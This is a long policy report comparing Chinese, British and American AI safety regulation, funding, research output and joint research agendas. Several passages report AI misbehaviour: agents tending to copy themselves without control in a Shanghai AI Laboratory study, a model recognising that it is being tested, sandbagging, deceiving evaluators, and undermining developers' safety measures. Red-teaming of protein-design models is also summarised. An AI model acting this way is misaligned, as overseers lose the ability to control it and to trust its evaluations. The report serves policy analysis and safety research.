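On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* calls it China's first systematic attempt to govern agents as a subject in their own right, after years of rules on filing and content. In the Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official explained that the policy was needed because agents have extensive permissions and act on their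 own, which creates risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour.

The policy lists better ways to detect, block and recover from agents' improper actions among the tools for China to develop, according to the bilingual text published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China. This is a research aim and does not require agents to pass a test before release. The Chinese phrase for improper actions literally means "non-compliant behaviour", which could cover anything from escaping a sandbox to breaking a content rule.

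The policy is also meant to spread the technology. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists 19 uses that officials want to encourage, and safety is only one of four main areas. The government wants agents and similar products to exceed 70% adoption by 2027. This gives officials a practical reason to care about control, because businesses will hesitate to adopt agents that delete files or pay the wrong supplier.

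The agencies support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so binding rules may follow in those sectors. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, high-risk sectors will also face filing requirements and product recalls, while companies in low-risk sectors will regulate themselves.

A mandatory standard for agents in general is at an early stage. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) instructs technical committees to draft, consult on and review "Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications". Brian Tse of Concordia AI told reporters the standard would be the world's first of its kind. In *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026), MLex expects the standard to extend Chinese governance beyond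 content moderation and training data to systems that act autonomously.

TC260 is also working on related rules. On 29 July 2026 it published draft requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* gives the comment period as two weeks. SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026) describes a proposed standard on agents' use of data, which would require people to double-check some high-risk operations. Officials intend to make identity codes for agents mandatory after pilot projects, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026).

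This is good evidence that Chinese regulation has moved beyond content, but it is too early to know which research it will require. The drafters of the mandatory standard could concentrate on identity, permissions and records, which engineers can already check. Or they could require companies to show that an agent stops when told to and doesn't break out of its sandbox. Only the second approach would create much demand for the research on deceptive models that TC260's Framework implies China needs.

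### British and American release duties

Neither Britain nor the United States has a national equivalent of the Chinese filing system. Pre-release testing by UK AISI and CAISI, the American testing scheme of June 2026 and the White House accord of September are all voluntary. American work on agents still consists of consultation and voluntary standards. NIST (2026) invited comments on agent security and planned meetings, starting in April, about what keeps particular industries from adopting AI.

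Some American states have imposed their own requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results when they release a new advanced model. These risks include a model helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks autonomously or escaping its developer's control. New York finalised a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2026.

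California specifies the dangers but lets the company choose the test and pass mark. A Chinese assessor can fail a chatbot for refusing 6% of permitted questions, whereas a Californian developer can choose an easy test of biological weapons risk as long as it describes its method. Publishing that description lets outside scientists criticise a weak test, which is harder when a company gives its results only to a regulator.

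British and American arrangements create demand for research on dangerous capabilities, such as uplift studies, simulated cyberattacks and ways to detect deliberate underperformance by models. Because much of the testing is voluntary, that demand depends on public budgets and companies' willingness to cooperate. The Chinese filing system creates more reliable demand, but mostly for methods of controlling text. Neither system requires every developer to pass a rigorous test for biological or cyber misuse.

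### Whether content methods work on dangerous capabilities

To meet the Chinese content standard, companies mainly attack their own models with test questions (red-teaming), block forbidden material with filters, and train models to refuse requests for it. These methods also give some protection against the use of models for weapons and cyberattacks.

Red-teaming a model that designs proteins works like a content test, in that testers look for requests that produce forbidden output, but they need different expertise. An ordinary reader can recognise a separatist leaflet, while recognising a dangerous protein takes a biologist or a specialised program. Researchers from Peking University and other Chinese and American universities red-teamed protein-design models using 429 experimentally confirmed toxins and viral proteins. AI Safety in China reports that their attacks succeeded up to 70% of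 the time in getting models to recreate harmful proteins despite safety filters.

The Chinese format of two question banks, one for questions a model should refuse and one for questions it should answer, is also worth copying. A chemistry model that refuses to explain how nerve agents affect the body would not help a doctor treating poisoned patients. Scale AI's chemistry questions address the same problem, and a tester could adapt the Chinese format to measure how often a model refuses safe questions and how often it answers dangerous ones.

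The pass marks would need to be stricter for requests about weapons. A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for political slogans, since one more does little harm, but someone seeking a weapon needs only one good answer and can keep trying. If each reworded request had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why UK AISI measures how long an expert takes to get past a model's safeguards as well as how often the model refuses.

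A keyword filter misses questions about laboratory steps if they don't name the toxin involved. Software trained to classify whole conversations should do better if specialists supply the training examples. Any filter outside the model also works only if whoever runs the model keeps it in place. The Chinese standard requires models on phones and other devices to have a built-in module that checks output against keywords, but a person who downloads an open-weight model can leave that module out.

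Researchers at Zhejiang University have extended refusal training to biology by adapting preference optimisation, which CAICT recommends for language models, to protein models. They used a database that links harmful and safe proteins by their biological properties, and report that the models became safer while remaining useful. However, ordinary refusal training is fragile in open-weight models because users can retrain them.

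Chinese researchers are working on this weakness too. A team at South China University of Technology trained models to answer dangerous requests with something irrelevant and harmless, so that a request for bomb instructions might produce instructions for making coffee. If an attacker retrains such a model, it is supposed to lose its general ability to follow instructions, which makes it useless to the attacker. Another team, from Peking and Tsinghua universities, tried to permanently erase dangerous knowledge from a model's internal calculations. It tested the method on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and reports better results than with other methods. Both teams are adapting content methods to dangers that the filing system barely tests for, but they tested their methods on benchmarks, so the results don't show how long the protections would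 survive a determined attacker.

Content methods help much less with harmful actions that nobody has requested, as Shanghai AI Laboratory showed in a separate study of self-replication. In one scenario, the load on an agent's system rose suddenly. In another, its operating resources were shrinking. Neither scenario included a forbidden request for the agent to refuse. The researchers watched whether the agent decided that it needed to act, formed an intention to copy itself, made a working copy and checked that the copy had achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. A bank of 2,000 questions could not have revealed this tendency, because the testers had to give each agent a job, tools and enough freedom to misbehave.

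## Funding and publications

Companies have little commercial reason to study failures that no release test covers, such as a model deceiving its operators, so research on these failures depends more on public grants, donations, and the budgets of universities and state laboratories. British grants for alignment closely follow UK AISI's research agenda. American and Chinese spending is much harder to match to official priorities, partly because much of it goes through institutions that also do other work.

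### Britain's Alignment Project

UK AISI pays outside researchers to study alignment through the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* described the initial £15 million as a meaningful addition to the field's funding. The UK government offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services computing credits, and private investment for companies that want to sell alignment methods. The credits matter because experiments on large models can cost more than a university department can afford.

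The project's advisers include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Shafi Goldwasser, a theoretical computer scientist. Goldwasser helped invent interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power checks the claims of a much more powerful prover. The institute's alignment team faces a similar problem when it asks how a human judge could settle a debate between two AI systems that know more than the judge.

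The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists the other funders, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the public research bodies UKRI and ARIA, the AI company Anthropic, and philanthropic organisations such as Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The American company OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, so the total overstates what the British state spends. Some developers are also helping to pay for research into faults in their own products, which seems fair but gives the institute a reason to be open about who chooses the projects.

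The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so fewer than one in 13 succeeded. The projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and include the "Scientist AI" initiative of the research organisation LawZero. This range fits the alignment team's method of turning gaps in a safety case into problems for specialists in other fields. For example, an economist could study which rewards would make honesty the winning strategy in a debate.

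Griffin writes that the 60 teams received the whole £27 million, but the government said that was the size of the fund and promised a second round. Griffin could be right, since an even split would give each team £450,000, well within the usual range of £50,000 to £1 million. However, the government runs the programme, so its account is probably more reliable.

The second round is in doubt. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, by August 2026 the institute had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A mathematician new to AI safety may accept a one-off grant for a single problem, but persuading a department to hire in the field, or a student to spend four years on a doctorate, requires steadier funding.

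### Public and private money in the United States

America's AI Action Plan names interpretability, control and robustness as research priorities, but does not show how much agencies spend on each. Federal money for these subjects can come through the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the defence research agency, and relevant grants may not mention AI safety. For instance, a project to stop a drone's vision system from misclassifying a bus as a tank might improve robustness in general, but a grant search limited to "AI safety" or "alignment" would probably miss it.

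CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is a poor measure of national funding because it pays for the centre's own work. The Alignment Project's £27 million pays for outside research over an unspecified number of years, so comparing the two sums would reveal little about how much either country values alignment.

Private donors may have more influence than either programme over what independent researchers study. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* estimates Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year, and predicts more than $1 billion by 2027 if Anthropic and OpenAI go public and enrich potential donors. This rough estimate is the author's own and combines several countries, but even its lower end is several times the size of the Alignment Project's fund. A young American researcher can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the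 US government nor a leading AI company considers important. The official American agenda therefore seems a particularly poor guide to the research Americans do.

### Why Chinese safety research depends on the state

Chinese researchers have far less access to private money. ChinaTalk argues that this shortage holds back independent safety work more than any lack of concern about AI risks. China has hundreds of billionaires, and one or two of them could fund a sizeable research field, but the legal system makes this difficult.

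China's 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party and encourages donations to causes the state already approves. Health received 37% of Chinese donations in 2023 and education 25%, while scientific research of all kinds received about 10%. Companies gave 77% of the money in China, whereas individuals gave 67% in the United States. An individual can usually back an unfamiliar cause more easily than a company can. Donations totaled roughly $21 billion in China and $557 billion in the United States.

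Foreign donors can't easily make up the difference. Under another 2016 law, overseas non-profits must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese non-profits received 80% to 90% of their funding from abroad before the law, and about the same share from within China a few years later.

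Most of the remaining work happens in state-backed institutions that also have other goals. CAICT advises the industry ministry on a wide range of subjects, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains models to be more capable. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a safety programme but also develops its own family of models, InternLM. Safety researchers there and at the other institutions must compete with colleagues for money and computing power, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much they get. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. Holding both posts may help research findings reach the standards quickly, but it also gives a few people a lot of influence.

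ChinaTalk's figures cover charitable funding, not Chinese state spending on safety. An estimate of state spending would have to include grants from the National Natural Science Foundation and the Ministry of Science and Technology, city programmes, and the relevant parts of the large institutes' budgets. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that local governments in the three largest AI hubs had issued policies on advanced models mainly to speed up development, though the policies also covered ethics and testing. Chinese experts were discussing minimum funding levels for safety research at the time, which suggests that some thought existing funding was too low.

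None of the British, American or Chinese sums above is a national total for technical AI safety research. They can be used to compare who pays and for what, but not to rank the three countries by total spending.

### Counting Chinese safety papers

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese AI safety papers. Its 2024 report defined a "frontier AI safety paper" as a paper or preprint to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially and which studied large general-purpose models or AI models for science. The definition included research on misuse for cyberattacks or weapons and on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. It excluded research on military AI and on protecting model parameters, data and computing centres from attack.

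Concordia AI sorted the papers into six classes, which it adapted from the work of the American researcher Dan Hendrycks.

| Class | What it covers | Chinese examples from 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions benefit society | Removing unwanted knowledge; teaching agents social norms |
| Robustness | Resistance to outside interference | Backdoors in shopping agents; misleading images |
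| Systemic safety | Wider risks, including cyberattack and scientific misuse | A test of chemistry misuse; watermarks; deepfake detection |
| Evaluations | Detecting dangerous abilities as they emerge | Questions on malware, biological harm and power-seeking |
| Interpretability | Explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings | Reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity |
| Other monitoring | Remaining ways to detect faults | Hidden triggers; whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy |

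Alignment was the largest class of papers, and research on the interpretability of advanced models was relatively scarce. This only partly matches TC260's Framework, which lists opaque reasoning as an inherent risk. University researchers had different interests from industry. Several influential industry associations had set up committees on AI safety and security, but these worked mainly on content and data. Content rules and academic papers therefore seem to reflect the interests of different groups, which is consistent with the division of labour between regulators and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory accounts for about one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk.

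Output averaged six papers a month from April 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the last six months of the count, which ended in May 2024. Concordia AI's latest annual report, released in July 2026, found that monthly output rose by roughly another 60% from June 2025 to April 2026, according to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Korea Times column by Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg.

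Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, cites the growing number of safety papers as one sign that China considers AI safety increasingly urgent. The increase is good evidence that more Chinese scientists are working on safety, but weaker evidence that they give it higher priority, because research on large models has grown too. If Chinese researchers also published 60% more papers on large models in general, safety's share of that research would be unchanged. If the 60% figure compares one month with another, a conference deadline could also explain part of the rise.

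### How definitions change the result

Concordia AI's list of leading Chinese safety groups shrank from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, although the number of papers had more than doubled. The decline came largely from a stricter rule, which required a group to have a senior researcher with at least three frontier safety papers in the past year. The two totals alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that Chinese interest was falling.

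The shortage of interpretability papers may also partly reflect Concordia AI's definition, which counts only work on large or scientific models. Researchers often study the internal workings of small models, which are cheaper to run and easier to examine. Concordia AI acknowledges that this partly explains the low number.

Counting only safety papers on large models could reverse a comparison between countries. Suppose country A publishes 100 safety papers on large models and 20 on small ones, while country B publishes 80 and 100. A would lead by 100 to 80 if only large-model papers were counted, even though B published more safety papers overall, 180 to 120. Both counts are accurate, but a report that gave only one would mislead.

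Searches in Chinese and English are also hard to compare. A search for the Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, would also return papers on stolen data and hacked servers, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A search for "AI safety" in English would return fewer of these papers and make Western research appear to focus more on accidents and misaligned models. Searching for both "safety" and "security" in English would reduce this problem but add many papers on ordinary cybersecurity.

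A count of "alignment" papers has a similar problem because the word has a broader meaning in China, and a single paper can mix the two meanings. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark, for example, tests both whether a model avoids harm, as Western researchers usually understand it, and whether it follows Chinese values such as harmony.

Research is also hard to assign to a country. Concordia AI lists Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, among the leading groups in China, but it left out ByteDance Research because the relevant researchers worked in the United States. International teams wrote some of the papers, and crediting each one to every country involved would count it more than once.

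The database covers only Chinese output, so it can't show whether China publishes more safety research than Britain or the United States, or a different mix. A fair comparison would apply the same rules to papers from all three countries, have people classify each paper by what its authors did rather than by its keywords, and report joint papers separately. It would also give safety papers as a share of all AI papers, since a country with a large AI field will publish more on almost any AI topic.

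### Which developers publish their tests

Chinese companies publish much less about safety than the growth in papers might suggest. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release over the past year, according to The Korea Times. The American firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the 857 models, or 1.1%, had results by launch.

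The two findings are compatible because Concordia AI measures whether a developer ever publishes safety results, while SemiAnalysis measures how likely a given model is to have them. A company that released 100 models in a year and published safety results with one of them would count as publishing under Concordia AI's measure but have a rate of 1% under SemiAnalysis's. The SemiAnalysis figure also covers several years before the recent rise in official concern, so it may understate current practice.

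SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released an advanced text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. It counted only specific results for a named model, such as its resistance to jailbreaks or its refusal rate, not general claims of safety testing. It acknowledged that companies could have run tests without publishing them. Unpublished tests are likely for public chatbots, which need a safety assessment before launch, but that assessment mostly covers content.

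SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but the American percentage might also be low if every small or experimental release since 2021 were counted. The Chinese figures show that outsiders have little information about most Chinese models, but not how large the gap between the two countries is.

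## Research priorities signed by scientists from both sides

Leading Chinese scientists have said publicly what they want safety researchers to work on, although few safety results for Chinese models are public. They and colleagues from Britain, the United States and other countries have drawn up two editions of the Singapore Consensus, a list of research problems. The first appeared in May 2025 and a longer one in July 2026. The list is the closest thing to a joint Chinese and Western research agenda, but it does not commit any government to anything.

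### The 2025 edition

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss a list of research priorities for AI safety. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a committee of eight drafted the list, sent it to everyone at the conference and revised it several times in response to their comments. Two of the eight, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, came from Tsinghua University, three came from American universities, and the other three worked in Canada or Singapore.

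The committee started from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and 13 other documents. These included one each from UK AISI and NIST, and three from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chinese scientists could change the draft, but the national government documents behind it were all British or American.

Everyone took part as an individual, although many had official or semi-official jobs. The Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI. The British contributors included three UK AISI staff members, one person from the public research funder ARIA, and academics from Oxford and Cambridge. The Americans worked mostly for universities, companies and non-profits, and none came from NIST or any other federal agency.

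Tegmark and colleagues divide the research into three areas: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. If a company wanted to sell a chatbot for chemists, for example, researchers who assess risk would measure how much it could also help a poisoner. They want measurements that other laboratories can repeat, and ways for outsiders to test a model without being able to steal it.

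In the second area, engineers specify what the chatbot should do, build it, and verify that it meets the specification. They also have to validate the specification, because a chatbot that refuses every question about chemistry might meet its specification and still be useless to chemists. Control begins after release, when the company might, for example, watch for a customer who spreads questions about a nerve agent over several accounts and block those accounts.

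### What changed in July 2026

A second conference, on 18 and 19 May 2026, brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which had been a subsection under control. It explains that misuse and malfunctions have become more common, so society has to prepare for failures as well as try to prevent them. In the chemistry example, resilience research might help suppliers screen suspicious orders and hospitals recover from an attack.

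The new area also covers shared incident reporting, faster fixes for software flaws, and ways to identify AI agents online. Governments have since moved in the same direction. That October, American agencies published their practices for AI incidents, and UK AISI took on similar work.

Casper and Mindermann also sort the priorities into seven policy areas, so that officials can find the research relevant to their work:

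- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models
- loss of control, including the oversight of AI that developers use to build more AI

Methods for blocking sexual images of children are fairly mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt them. Research on loss of control is much less advanced. Developers now use AI systems to check the safety of other AI systems, but scientists still lack basic measures of how much AI research is automated. Two months later, TC260 warned about self-improving models, a closely related concern, in the preface to version 3.0 of its Framework.

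The 2026 edition gives a rough timetable for some of its priorities, although it does not rank the seven areas. Casper and Mindermann write that a major biological attack with the help of AI may be possible "within months or years", and that better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months.

#### The companion report on agents

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its current task. Others include traceable identity, the ability to interrupt an agent, and human approval for actions with serious consequences. The report also describes what Chinese, American, Singaporean and EU bodies recommend on these subjects, and how companies apply those recommendations.

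Least privilege is one of the clearest points of agreement. China's industry ministry tells organisations not to run agents with administrator privileges, and NIST and CAISI have suggested different levels of trust for different uses. Huawei's cloud business points out that an agent built on the popular OpenClaw software can run directly on its user's computer with the user's permissions, so anyone who hijacks the agent controls the whole machine.

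The companion also gives official Chinese work a larger role than it had in the 2025 drafting. A TC260 research report on agent safety is one of the main sources for its list of hazards. The writers call their findings exploratory and acknowledge that developers and governments agree less about agents than about older AI risks. Research on groups of interacting agents is particularly immature.

#### Who joined and who left

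| Contributors | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese members of the leading committee | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Chinese state-backed research bodies | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| UK AISI staff | 3 | 1 |
| NIST or CAISI staff | None | None |

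It matters that Chinese companies have joined, because they would have to apply much of the research. The new committee members include Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, whose post at TC260 gives him a direct way to bring ideas from Singapore into Chinese standards.

Concordia AI gained influence too. Its head, Brian Tse, joined the committee, and it supplied two of the seven writing coordinators, including one of the three lead writers. The 2025 edition had no writing coordinator from a Chinese organisation. Because Concordia AI also co-wrote Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, similarities to that framework are weak evidence of wider Chinese agreement.

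### Five problems and the official texts

If the Consensus reflects national priorities, its research problems should also appear in what the three governments publish. The table checks five of them.

| Research problem | China | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that still work when a model recognises them | TC260 lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk | UK AISI studies sandbagging | CAISI studies cheating in tests, and covert behaviour in adversaries' systems |
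| Safeguards that survive changes to open-weight models | TC260 warns that users can remove safeguards | UK AISI studies how to keep dangerous knowledge out of models | No separate item, though the Action Plan's robustness research could cover it |
| Measuring uplift towards biological weapons | TC260 names the danger but not this method | UK AISI runs studies with novices | CAISI's mandate names the danger but not this method |
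| Identity and limited permissions for agents | TC260 recommends both | No team for it in UK AISI's 2025 agenda | NIST supports research on agent identity |
| Oversight of models more capable than their overseers | TC260 requires human control but has no comparable research programme | UK AISI's alignment team studies debate | The Action Plan includes control research, but CAISI has no comparable programme |

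The first problem now arises in practice. Casper and Mindermann cite an evaluation by the testing company Apollo Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often stated that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The problem is also one of the closest matches between the British and Chinese texts.

The 2026 edition compares two kinds of protection for open-weight models. In one study, filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning dangerous skills than methods applied after training did. The best methods for erasing such knowledge from a finished model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, which an attacker could easily exceed with a rented computer.

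China has shown official interest in this problem beyond TC260's Framework. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference released in July 2025, calls for "technical safety guidelines for open source communities". Concordia AI notes that the conference issued the plan, not the central government directly, and that nobody has said which body will carry it out. The plan also calls for more research on interpretability, as the Consensus does, but such a call is a weaker sign of commitment than a funded programme would be.

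On biological weapons, the contributors ask for uplift studies, which UK AISI already does, and for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. CAICT staff contributed to the 2026 edition, although CAICT's own benchmark checks for forbidden text rather than measuring uplift. Their involvement suggests that British and Chinese scientists could agree on what a better test should measure, though CAICT may not change its tests.

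American work on agent identity is closer to TC260's recommendations than to anything in UK AISI's 2025 agenda, so Britain and the United States do not always form one side.

The last problem, overseeing models more capable than their overseers, is mainly a British priority, and the contributors have reservations about UK AISI's approach to it. Casper and Mindermann include debate among the methods worth studying but warn that it might not work for systems with superhuman abilities. They add that a method for supervising very capable models isn't necessarily good for safety, because developers could use it to build models that people cannot reliably monitor.

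### What the list leaves out

The largest omission from the 2026 edition is content security in the Chinese political sense. No priority concerns stopping a chatbot from advocating separatism or criticising the Communist Party, although Chinese companies have to test for both. The edition also omits the American priority of finding out whether Chinese models repeat the party's claims, the struggle for dominance of technical standards, and the foreign export controls that TC260 treats as a safety risk.

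The organisers limited the list to technical research, and The Decoder (2025) reports that they intentionally left out political questions. They also looked for areas of mutual interest, where a country or company would lose little by sharing results. Tegmark and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. Export controls are not an area of mutual interest because one country imposes them to hold another back.

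When the contributors discuss forbidden content, they choose examples that nobody defends. They recommend shared filters to remove child abuse images and instructions for biological weapons from training data. A Chinese and an American laboratory could build such a filter together without discussing censorship. If the filter also had to remove criticism of the Communist Party, the American laboratory would refuse, and the two would probably lose the shared work on weapons too.

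Broad definitions also helped scientists from both sides sign. Casper and Mindermann note that much current alignment research aims to make AI behave "as intended", which leaves open whose intentions count. That phrase covers both the political and the technical meanings of "alignment" in Chinese documents. The 2026 edition also encourages research on systems that respect relevant laws, but doesn't specify what researchers should do if those laws require censorship.

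The contributors may have agreed to less on hardware than it seems. They support devices built into chips that could show who is running what, so that countries can check one another's promises without revealing company secrets. They also want ways to monitor both legal and illegal distribution of computing power. The same technology could help enforce export controls, so Chinese officials might reject a project that Chinese scientists consider useful.

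The organisers made a list possible by setting aside the most divisive parts of the official agendas before anyone began to look for agreement. Scientists from all three countries consider the listed research worthwhile, but readers cannot infer from the list how much of each country's official agenda is shared.

### The Shanghai statement

In July 2025, a smaller group issued a more pointed statement at the fourth session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Shanghai. IDAIS is a series of meetings between senior scientists, mainly from China and the West. The group said that some current AI systems have both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' safety measures. Concordia AI notes that earlier statements had mostly treated such risks as future ones.

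IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the statement's three requests. Developers should provide evidence that their advanced models are safe, through rigorous tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Countries should agree on red lines for AI behaviour and on ways to verify that nobody crosses them. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, instead of adding protections to a finished model.

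Only the last request is addressed mainly to researchers, but the others also depend on their work. A red line against deception is of little use if inspectors cannot tell a deceptive model from an honest one that makes mistakes. Verification across borders is even harder, because an inspector needs to check a model without learning a company's secrets.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue, along with researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory. A fifth session, held in London in 2026, addressed the potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

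### Whether the agreement counts

Sceptics can reasonably reply that none of these people signed for their governments. The Singapore documents list people who attended or commented, not signatories, and nothing indicates that every contributor supports every item. The organisers of the Singapore Conference on AI wanted research areas that were "broadly agreed to be valuable" (*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025). That is a low bar, since a scientist can consider a research area valuable without wanting to spend any money on it.

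Institutes with very different priorities could therefore endorse the same broad list. For example, one might spend 60% of its budget on agent security and 2% on deceptive models, while another did the reverse. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that the contributors do not all agree on how to rank the research. The 2025 edition does not show what to do first, as a roadmap normally would, although *Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy website, calls it a "globally aligned research roadmap".

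CAICT's priorities, for example, could not be inferred from its staff's signatures. Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, and his colleague Hu Naying both signed the Shanghai statement. Four months later, CAICT's report on AI safety gave loss of control in humanlike systems only medium to low priority. The two positions are compatible, because the statement was about behaviour already visible in some models and the report's rating was about a more distant danger.

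The two sides also disagree more deeply about what the words mean, a difference that China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls fundamental. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on President Xi's 2026 speech in Shanghai says it contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but doubts that this shows concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theoretical journal seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement and power.

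Some Chinese scholars expect disagreement to continue even over technical work. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua, writes that where to place red lines, where test data comes from and which behaviour to restrain will remain contentious. She still supports independent checks that keep a model's parameters and trade secrets private. Her position seems realistic, because two countries can use the same inspection method while disagreeing about where to set the limit.

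Joint research does not require a shared ranking of priorities, which is the best reply to the sceptics. A British team that ranks deceptive models first and a Chinese team that ranks them fifth can still run the same experiment if each has some funding for it. The scientists also have closer ties to their governments than the phrase "individual capacity" suggests. Zhou helps to set Chinese standards, CAICT advises a ministry, and UK AISI's staff work for the British government. Their agreement on hidden abilities and open-weight models matters more because TC260 and UK AISI name the same problems in their own documents.

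This reply is weaker for the United States because, although American professors and companies helped write both editions, neither lists a contributor from CAISI or NIST. US government work on agent identity still closely matches the listed priorities. On deceptive models and the oversight of very capable systems, however, the American contributors mostly represent the priorities of universities, companies and private donors, and the US government has not committed to the same research.

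## Government talks and candidates for joint research

American and Chinese officials have agreed on much less about AI than scientists from the two countries have. Their few agreements are still useful evidence of shared priorities, because a government that joins its main rival in naming a danger has to defend that choice at home. Between 2024 and 2026, the two governments went from a disappointing first meeting to a promise to warn each other about AI incidents.

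### From Geneva to Beijing

The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and officials from both countries continued the discussion in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese found talk of misalignment and loss of control "a bit abstract" and less relevant to how AI was spreading in China.

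The named sources for this account are American. One of them, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, does not believe that China was as uninterested in humanlike AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed. But the account fits the Chinese documents of the time, in which Siddiqui and colleagues found little concern about AI that evades human oversight. The account no longer describes the official position well, since both Xi and TC260 now call for measures against loss of control.

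In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement requires little safety research, but under it an officer could still make that decision based on a false warning from an AI system.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found little interest. According to the Los Angeles Times, that changed in spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to start an official dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that the two governments had not officially discussed AI for more than two years. The talks seem to have restarted more because testers could demonstrate a dangerous capability than because of any argument about future misalignment.

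### The incident channel

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The American trade representative said that the talks excluded export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

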